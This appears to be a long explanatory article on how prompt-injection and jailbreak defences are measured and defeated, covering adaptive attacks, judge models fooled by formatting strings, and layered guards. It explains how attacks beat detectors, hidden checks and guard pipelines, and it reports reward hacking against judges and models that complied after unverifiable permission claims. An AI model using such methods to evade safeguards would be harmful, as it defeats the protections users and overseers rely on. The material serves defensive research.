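Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some rates give the share of attempts that succeed, and others give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 15 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds three times, all in the same scenario, the rate is 2% per attempt and 10% per scenario. The rate can also depend on whether the test included the safeguards around the model in the finished product, such as classifiers that screen what it reads.

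Much of the outside testing comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one of these competitions, which involved staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as British and American government institutes. To test Astra, OpenAI used 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks and its own automated attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat covered the earlier Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and also reported the results for Opus 4.6.

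| Model and date of system card | Test | What the rate counts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks | at least one success in 15 attempts | on | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacks | single attempts | not specified | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks | single attempts | not specified | 0.2% |
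| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks | at least one success in 15 attempts | not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | browser agent | single attempts | off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | agent operating a screen | single attempts | off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | agent operating a screen | at least one success in 200 attempts | off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |

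The table can't be used to rank the companies. In the Gray Swan results, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% when OpenAI reported it and 20.0% when Anthropic did. Either the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty or the companies ran them differently, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly. Within each company's results, the newer model did better. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's was lower than Opus 4.8's 5.5%. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark. The company tested the public version, in which a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8.

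Attack success rates from different times can be misleading to compare, even within one company. Anthropic earlier reported that 8.0% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards, and 1.4% with improved safeguards, when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts per environment. It later reported a rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The later results also show rates falling from one generation of models to the next, with Sonnet 4.6 at 50.7%, so the increase probably reflects a harder test rather than worse models.

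How much safeguards help also depends on how many times an attacker tries. They cut the success rate of a single attempt against the Opus 4.8 browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, but cut the success rate over 200 attempts against the Opus 4.6 agent only from 78.6% to 57.1%. These are different models and products, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Opus 4.6 results show that attempts aren't independent, because if each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed rate was lower because some scenarios resisted every attempt while others gave way easily, so an attacker who can find the weak scenarios will do better than average.

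OpenAI's figure of 0.21% is a large improvement on the 3.77% reported for Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The improvement may partly reflect practice against similar attacks, because the automated attacker in that test comes from the same programme that OpenAI uses to train its models against injections. Gray Swan's attacks are a better check on the improvement, but they date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so they don't show how Astra would fare against people who had studied it.

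Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resisting prompt injection than in any other area of agentic safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

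Low success rates matter because an attacker can repeat an injection with almost no effort. If the single-attempt rate of 0.2% held for ordinary email, an injection in a message that a thousand assistants read would succeed about twice.

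## Detectors and judges that are themselves models

A classifier that screens what a model reads can sharply reduce the success rate of prompt injections, as it did in Anthropic's browser tests. But the classifier is usually a trained model too, with its own threshold, so an attacker can search for inputs that mislead both it and the planning model.

The earlier example of a thousand-pixel image shows why a second model may not be enough. The image scored 7 against a threshold of 4, and an attacker could get it past the classifier by shifting every pixel by a little over 0.03. Suppose the designers add a detector that is also linear, with weights of the same size but learned from different data. On about half of the pixels, the shift that lowers the classifier's score raises the detector's. The attacker leaves those pixels alone and shifts the other 500 by a little over 0.06, twice as much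 as before. Both scores then fall by just over 3, so the attack still works.

Carlini and Wagner got a similar result with real networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models and the detectors that protect them. A theorem linking detection to classification, covered later, gives one reason to expect this pattern.

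### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier systems rather than on adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that specific defence.

Suppose a guard for the email assistant was trained on 5,000 old injections, most of which openly tell the model to disregard its instructions. It might catch 99% of another thousand from the same collection. But a sender who knows how the guard works will write something that the collection hardly covers, such as a dull note about office procedure. The 99% correctly measures how well the guard detects old attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the guard would detect this sender's.

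Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, a principle Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. They argue that tests of language-model defences fall short of this standard, and are even weaker than the tests researchers ran on image classifiers a decade ago. Some designers only reuse lists of known attacks, while others run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

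A successful attack proves that the defence can fail, but even a good adaptive test cannot prove that it is secure, because testers who find no successful attack may have given up too early.

### Twelve defences against attackers who had studied them

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

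- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around the input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds wording tuned to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors.
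- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The attacks were of four kinds. Gradient methods use a model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text will help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts. In the search attack, a language model revises earlier attempts based on how the target responded. In the fourth kind, people wrote the attacks. The researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences or the attacks.

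The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. In jailbreak tests on a standard set of harmful requests, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of the requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of injections, and the search attack raised this to 96%.

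The injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated messages, files and travel bookings. The researchers chose 80 scenarios and gave the search up to 800 queries in each. The table shows results for Gemini-2.5 Pro, with those for GPT-5 Mini in the last column. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted.

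| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of an old, fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success | Success of the search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
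| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the attack success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to above 95% with the search. The 1% matches their result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded about as often with Spotlighting as without it, so even the easy test gave little evidence that the defence worked.

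A fixed attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a designer who tested only on that model could have added any of these defences, recorded an attack success rate of 0% and wrongly credited the defence. The search attack was also less successful on GPT-5 Mini, and three defences seemed to reduce its success rate further, from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. The researchers say that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which doesn't fit the result for Spotlighting, although they also warn that single runs of the search vary a good deal.

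Among the detectors, PIGuard resisted attacks best, at 71%, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, about half as many as without a defence. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. All four detectors slowed the search, raising the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, but a program can easily make that many attempts.

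The detectors failed because the successful attacks often looked like routine notes about office procedure. A detector that flagged all such notes would block much of an office's legitimate mail. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

The two hidden checks failed for a different reason. MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs lead to the same action, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. When the attacking program was also given MELON's paper and code, it found text that triggered the action only in the run with the user's request, and the rate rose to 95%. Most of the attack's success still came from repeated attempts and from seeing how the target responded.

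Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The successful attacks let the detector repeat the word but redefined the rest of the task, so that a model meant to judge the mood of a message judged whether it was spam instead. Its accuracy on the spam task was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

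The researchers left out designs that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, injected text could not have changed such a plan. The results are therefore evidence only against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

### What the human attackers added

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing injections for the same benchmark. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, but after each attempt they could see the assistant's reasoning and actions.

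The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. In each scenario, at least one of the hundreds of people in the contest succeeded, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated search was therefore already about as good as a keen individual, but a company that relies on it alone will miss attacks that a crowd would find.

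The contest's success rates per attempt are much harder to interpret. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to help the attacker, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had. Some other pairings also had a higher success rate with a defence than without.

### One round or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, measured how often attacks succeed when the attacker can keep trying. Language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios. After each round, the attacking model saw the defending model's reply and could change its approach, while the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

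Repeated attempts could produce that increase even without learning. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who never changed its approach would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time. Measuring the value of adapting would require comparing the 15 rounds with 15 attempts by an attacker who sees no replies.

A model's average on the benchmark can hide a weak point. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Each scenario had few runs, so the uncertainty ranges are wide (36% to 80% for Opus, 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4), but they don't overlap. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, so a defence that withstands one attacking model may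 still fail against another.

### How harmless formatting can change a verdict

Some guards are judge models, which are language models that developers prompt for a verdict on a text. Developers also use judges to grade answers when training other models. Many judges answer in one word, such as "Yes" or "No".

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, set out the arithmetic behind that word. When the judge has finished reading, its state is a list of numbers, h. It has one list of weights for "No" and another for "Yes", and it uses them to calculate a score z for each word. The verdict depends on the difference:

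F = z(No) − z(Yes) = (w(No) − w(Yes)) · h + b

Here w(No) and w(Yes) are the two lists of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. The verdict is "No" if F is above zero and "Yes" if it is below. The final decision compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as in the spam filter described earlier, however complicated the steps that produce h.

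Suppose a judge reads a wrong answer and gives "No" a score of 3.2 and "Yes" a score of 2.1. F, the "No" score minus the "Yes" score, is 1.1, and the judge rejects the answer. If an added heading lowers the "No" score to 2.8 and raises the "Yes" score to 2.9, F becomes −0.1 and the judge accepts the answer, even though it is still wrong.

There are two plausible explanations for why headings, list markers or labels can have this effect. The first is that a language model has learned what usually follows a certain kind of formatting. A heading that normally introduces a finished solution may make the model more likely to approve, and a label that normally opens a new turn in a conversation may make it continue as if the checking were over. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* gives roughly this explanation. The second is that if a phrase appears 50 times as often in the harmless training examples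 as in the harmful ones, a guard may treat it as evidence of harmlessness wherever it occurs. Spammers exploited the same weakness in email filters by adding innocent words to their messages.

Neither explanation is firmly proven. Li and colleagues found that the successful strings tended to push h in a similar direction, towards "Yes". But they looked only at strings that had already worked, and they say this doesn't show what caused the change.

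### Wrong answers marked as right

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues showed that very short strings, some no longer than a punctuation mark, could make a judge accept a wrong answer. Li and colleagues later tried the ten strings that Zhao's team had chosen by hand on six general-purpose judges. On three sets of questions, at least one of the strings worked on an average of 54% to 72% of the wrong answers that a judge had at first rejected. On a fourth set, of school-level maths problems, the average was 96.5%.

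Li and colleagues then built a program that finds such strings automatically. Its strings read like ordinary text, unlike the gibberish that earlier automated attacks produced, so a filter for strange-looking input would probably miss them. The strings worked more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presented the same program as a threat to security controls in a report that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 10 March 2026. It claims a 99% success rate in bypassing controls, and says that retraining on the strings found can bring this close to zero. Both figures are the vendor's own, published without a table of results in an article that also promotes its products.

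The research paper supports a narrower claim, because its experiments concern wrong answers that a judge marked as correct, mostly in maths. Li and colleagues state that they did not try to get past safety filters. In the tests with the highest success rates, the string replaced the whole answer, and an attack counted as successful if any string in a large set worked. One set contained 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was about 30%.

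An attacker trying to get a harmful text past a guard has to keep the text, so the more relevant test is the one in which the researchers added a string to a wrong answer without removing the answer. The rate in that test was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a model built to mark maths answers, and 27.5% for a small Llama model. It was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for two specialised judges. Some judges still have a serious weakness, but these rates are far below 99%.

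The strings also worked for different reasons on different judges. When the researchers removed every string that contained special symbols or words related to the verdict, the success rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. On a larger Qwen judge it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words could also change its verdict. Filtering such symbols and words out of the input would therefore largely protect Omni-Judge from these strings but barely help the Qwen judge.

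This kind of failure can happen without an outside attacker. A model in training gets a reward when the judge approves its answer, so it may learn to write whatever the judge wrongly approves. The researchers trained a model against the Qwen judge ten times on each of two sets of maths problems. The judge's verdicts collapsed into approving wrong answers in five runs on one set and three on the other. After they retrained the judge on the strings from their search, this happened in none of the 20 runs. But the problem persisted in one test that trained a 7-billion-parameter model and in another that used a different judge.

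### Did the retrained judges face new attacks?

Several of the twelve defences failed because they relied on retraining against known attacks, so an attack success rate close to zero means little unless the retrained judge has also been tested on new attacks. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge and reduced the attack success rate on maths questions from at least 96% to between 2% and 6%. They drew the test strings from the same collection as the retraining strings, so the result showed that the judge could learn to reject strings from that collection, but not that it would reject others.

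The later version, accepted for the NeurIPS conference in 2026, includes harder tests. Retraining on a more varied set of strings cut the success rate from 32.3% to 10.0% on strings found with other families of models. Against 3,954 newly discovered strings, the rate was 12.3%. Retraining did protect against new strings, but "near zero" overstates how well.

Two other judges in the paper were also less robust than earlier results suggested. Zhao and colleagues' hardened judge almost never accepted their own ten strings, but it accepted the newer strings 2% to 10% of the time when they replaced the whole answer. Another judge, general-verifier, seemed even stronger because strings found on other models never worked on it in one set of maths problems. When the researchers designed an attack for that judge's input format, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on the same set. The earlier 0% reflected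 how poorly the strings transferred, and was little evidence of how well the judge would resist an attack made for it.

### EchoGram

HiddenLayer, another company that sells AI security, described a related attack in 2025 under the name EchoGram. The attacker looks for pieces of text that are much more common in one class of a guard's training data than in the other, and adds them to an input. Many of these pieces have no effect on the model behind the guard, so the guard's verdict changes while the model still follows the original attack. An attacker who knows which public datasets the guard was probably trained on can look for suitable text without access to the guard.

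HiddenLayer showed examples of changed verdicts from an older version of its own classifier, a commercial classifier and Qwen3Guard, an open judge model that rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe. On the smallest Qwen3Guard, single pieces of text worked only occasionally, but combinations worked more often. The same combinations also changed verdicts on a larger version, so a company that replaces a guard with a bigger model from the same family may remain vulnerable to the same attacks. The method can also make harmless messages look hostile.

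The company gives no overall success rate, so its examples prove that the weakness exists but don't show how common it is. The company also suggests that the guards around GPT-4, Claude and Gemini share the flaw, but it did not demonstrate this on those guards. It did show that the hostile text still worked on GPT-4o after a different classifier had let it through.

### Attackers who simply claim permission

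A defender might fairly object that tests in which attackers train an attacking model or search for unusual strings are unrealistic, because many people who misuse AI will never do either. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, gives evidence for this objection. The report, which Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covered on 4 August, examines chat logs that criminals and security testers had left on computers they used. According to Talos, none of them used elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. Most simply told the model that they owned the system they wanted to attack, or that the work was part of a security contest, and the model often complied.

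In one case, a man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first objected that his messages came close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model withdrew its objection and made up an explanation for dataset names that suggested otherwise. Its verdict depended on a claim it couldn't check, so better training on hostile wording would not have helped.

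Models refused some requests. One declined to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation. Another objected to helping a man who ran a network for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had built his tools. A third refused to look for flaws in an app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram, so the user switched to a model without such restrictions, which did the work.

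Cisco Talos doesn't say how often a claim of permission worked. It could study only people who had left their logs where others could find them, which careful attackers are less likely to do. The report also concerns models' own refusals, so it doesn't show how separate guard models would have performed.

Someone who wants a jailbroken model's help with a crime can give up on a well-guarded model and use another. But an attacker who wants to steal an office's data through its email assistant has to beat that assistant's defences, and so has a reason to study them. Even if most jailbreaks use simple tricks, we may therefore learn little from them about targeted prompt injections.

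The adaptive tests are also unrealistic in some ways. In the tests of separate detectors, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. Unit 42 says its program needs only an ordinary user's access, but the program measures the gap between the judge's scores for two words, and few products show users those scores. The people in the contest had no such scores, but they could watch the assistant work. An attacker with less feedback would probably need more attempts, but one who had bought the same product or downloaded the same open guard could practise privately with as much feedback as the researchers had.

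Defenders can use typical-case and worst-case tests for different decisions. A typical-case test uses attacks collected from real use to estimate how much everyday abuse a guard will stop and whether that is worth its false alarms. A worst-case test uses adaptive attackers to find out whether someone determined can get through and roughly how many attempts it takes. If a guard stops 99% of everyday abuse but a patient attacker beats it within 50 attempts, a company might sensibly use it to reduce the number of incidents its staff handle, but should not rely on it alone to stop an email assistant from sending the payroll to a stranger.

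## What layers of defence add, and when they fail together

A company whose guard stops everyday abuse but not a patient attacker can add more guards. Security engineers call this defence in depth if an attack must get past every defence to succeed. They also call it the Swiss cheese model, because each layer has holes but the next layer usually covers them. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite the idea in their safety plans.

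### Multiplying the misses

The argument for layers assumes that each layer misses only some attacks, that an attack does harm only if every layer misses it, and that the misses are independent, so one layer's miss doesn't make a miss by the next any more likely. If so, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attack in a thousand.

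The weak premise is that the guards fail independently. Suppose 5% of attacks have some feature that every guard overlooks, such as the style of a dull office memo, which got past several detectors in the previous section. Each guard still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared weakness. Even if their other misses are independent, attacks get past all the guards much more often than they would if every miss were independent.

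| Number of guards, each missing 10% | Joint misses if all misses are independent | Joint misses if 5% of attacks pass every guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With the shared weakness, three guards miss fifty times as many attacks as you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates, and the last guard stops almost none of the attacks that get past the first two. Designers can detect this only by running the same attacks through all the guards and counting how many get past every one.

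Even if the true joint failure rate is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate also covers only the attacks tested, and an adaptive attacker will try others.

Layers also add false alarms. If three guards each block 1% of harmless requests independently, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The total is lower if they tend to block the same requests, and falls to 1% if they always do. Similar guards therefore add fewer false alarms, but they are also bad at catching each other's misses.

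A company that can tolerate a total false-alarm rate of only 1% would have to hold each of three independent guards to about 0.33%. To do that, it would have to raise their thresholds, and each guard would then miss more than 10% of attacks. At the same total false-alarm rate, a single better guard may catch more attacks than three weaker ones.

### Why guards miss the same attacks

Developers often build several guards from one base model, a general language model that they then train for a narrower task. If the base model handles some inputs badly, such as rare languages or disguised requests, the guards built from it are likely to handle them badly too. Developers also train guards on the same public collections of jailbreaks, so if a kind of attack is missing from those collections, none of the guards has been trained on it. An attack made for one model can also work on another, as the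 image experiments of 2013 showed.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They believed this was the first systematic study of the question. They worked with small images and gave the attacker white-box access. In one test they combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

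Without detectors, the attacker had to change an image by 0.11 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values that range from 0 to 1. Beating all three detectors raised this to 0.18, about 60% more, but people still couldn't see the change.

The researchers suspected that transfer made the attacker's task easier, so they also built attacks against each detector alone and tried them on the other two. The success rates ranged from 18% to 96%. Images designed to beat either of the other detectors also beat the one by Feinman's team at least 92% of the time, but images designed to beat Feinman's detector beat the others only 18% and 21% of the time. It seems that almost any attack could beat Feinman's detector, rather than that all three shared a weakness. The combined attack didn't need transfer, since it worked on all three detectors at once.

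He and colleagues also attacked defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One defence compared a classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On handwritten digits, beating this combination took 23% more change to the image than beating the colour reduction alone, but on colour photographs it took less change. Another defence, a group of specialist classifiers, raised the required change by 81% over an undefended classifier. Combining defences meant that some attacks needed larger changes, but the changes stayed small and the attacks succeeded on every image.

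### A pipeline attacked one layer at a time

McKenzie and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar test on language models. They put an input guard and an output guard around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They set every system to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favours the defender.

The researchers first compared existing open guard models with a simple alternative, the general-purpose model Gemma 2 prompted with a few worked examples. Gemma 2 did best overall, ahead even of ShieldGemma, a specialised guard trained from the same base model. They then attacked the Gemma 2 pipeline with ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen because any real answer could cause severe harm. The attack success rate is the share of these requests for which at least one of 40 rephrasings produced an answer that a judge model gave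 the highest harm rating.

| Attack on the pipeline | What the attacker could observe | Attack success rate | Computing time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary attack, which rephrases requests persuasively | only the pipeline's answers | 0% | not applicable |
| Attack that targets each layer in turn | which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 hours on a high-end processor |
| Attack developed on a substitute pipeline | everything about the substitute | 33% | 15 hours |

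A designer who had tested the pipeline only against the ordinary attacks would have thought it was nearly perfect. For the 71% attack, the researchers found a separate weakness in each layer and exploited them all in a single request, so they didn't need a weakness that the guards shared. Even if the layers fail independently on ordinary attacks, that independence gives no protection against this kind of attack, because the attacker makes them all fail on the same request.

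The 33% result suggests that the two sets of guards share weaknesses. The guards in the substitute pipeline used a different model family, Qwen3, and much simpler prompts, but inputs that fooled them often fooled the Gemma 2 guards too.

The 71% figure comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and the results varied. For the transfer attack, the researchers saved time by trying candidates on the target's individual guards, which a real outsider might not be able to do. They also say that this attack would have failed against an output guard that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. The layers still gave some protection, since the attack that reached 71% succeeded less often than ordinary rephrasing did against the unguarded model.

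The guards in the experiment were small open models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. But McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking the components separately also exposed weaknesses in the pipelines around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

Most of their advice to defenders aims to stop attackers from working on one layer at a time. Developers should keep the guards and closely related models out of open releases and separate moderation services, where attackers could practise on them. They can also train guards on private data or start from an unreleased base model, so that an attacker's substitute resembles the real guard less. Refusals should look the same whichever layer caused them, for reasons the next section explains. These measures make the weaknesses harder to find but don't remove them, so the researchers also call for better guards, perhaps with larger models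 and more varied training data.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for layers comes from Anthropic's tests of its own guards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model turned the list into example requests and answers. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by disguising them with known jailbreak methods, then trained an input guard and an output guard on the results. The output guard rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

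In a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, a model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%. The rate was this low because the attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the guards. Training the model to refuse harmful requests cut the rate to 14%, adding the input guard cut it to 2%, and adding the output guard cut it to 0.5%. The output guard therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that the other layers had let through. This is good evidence that a second guard helps, but working out whether the two guards' misses are independent would also require the output guard's miss rate on the attacks that the input guard had stopped.

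The main test was a red-teaming exercise, in which outsiders attacked the system for prizes of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

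But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have offered it to customers. The researchers then built a more practical system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The red-teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the practical system, although the paper's summary mentions those hours close to the 0.38% figure.

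Layers also depend on the software that connects them. One participant's apparent success against the prototype came from an error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output guard had flagged it.

A public challenge with eight questions followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in a week. Four teams won prizes, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers.

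### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original pair of guards, one of which scored the request and the other the answer. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input guard by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also have the model answer in innocent-seeming substitute terms, which got past the output guard because it had no access to the request. The harm was visible only when the request and answer were read together, so Anthropic's researchers trained an exchange guard that scores them together.

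These disguises also worsen the answers the attacker gets. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 32.3% with one such disguise and 49% with another. A guard that forces attackers to use disguises can therefore reduce the value of the answers it fails to block. The gap between the two lower scores also suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

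The table compares four systems, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. An attack counts as a high-risk find if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the refusal rate is an upper limit on false alarms.

| System | Cost of the guards, relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk finds |
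|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard and output guard | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange guard | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two exchange guards in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then exchange guard | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The probe in the last system is a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal values. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed those values while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high, the system runs a separate exchange guard and combines the two scores. In about 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody got this system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, and the only high-risk finding took 30 hours.

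The savings are large and well documented, but the gain in security is less certain. High-risk finds fell from 0.019 per thousand attempts on the first system (13 finds) to 0.005 on the last (one find), a difference that could easily be chance with so few finds. The questions and the payment scheme also changed between the two tests.

Participants in the prize programme found no universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange guards, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The same could happen to the final system, despite its clean record over 1,736 hours. McKenzie and colleagues had already warned that a time-limited exercise with human attackers, such as the one in 2025, can lead people to severely overestimate a system's security.

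The two-stage systems also differ from defence in depth as described above. The second stage receives only what the first stage flags, about 5.5% of traffic in the final system, so it never sees an attack that the first stage misses. In a simple sequence of this kind, an attack gets through if either stage misses it, while a harmless request is refused only if both stages flag it. Assuming the stages' errors are independent, if the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 10%, the system misses about 10.9%. If the first stage wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests and the second 1%, the system refuses only 0.1%. The arrangement saves money and reduces wrongful refusals, but it needs a first stage that misses very few attacks.

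The probe may still make the guards' errors less alike. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of the probe and a separate guard model were less closely related than those of two separate guard models. Averaging the probe with a guard also stopped more attacks than averaging two guards, even though all had learned from the same kind of examples. Guards that observe different things, such as internal values and text, may therefore share fewer weaknesses than guards that both read the same text. But the attacks were old, and nobody had designed them to fool the probe. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded monitors of internal values.

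### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's red-teaming exercises mainly rewarded universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours.

The distinction matters most when an attacker needs many answers. Making a chemical weapon takes a series of steps, and a novice can't tell whether the instructions for any step are correct. Based on their most successful participant, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, that chance would be 60%. They present their model as an illustration, and they assume the steps are independent and equally difficult.

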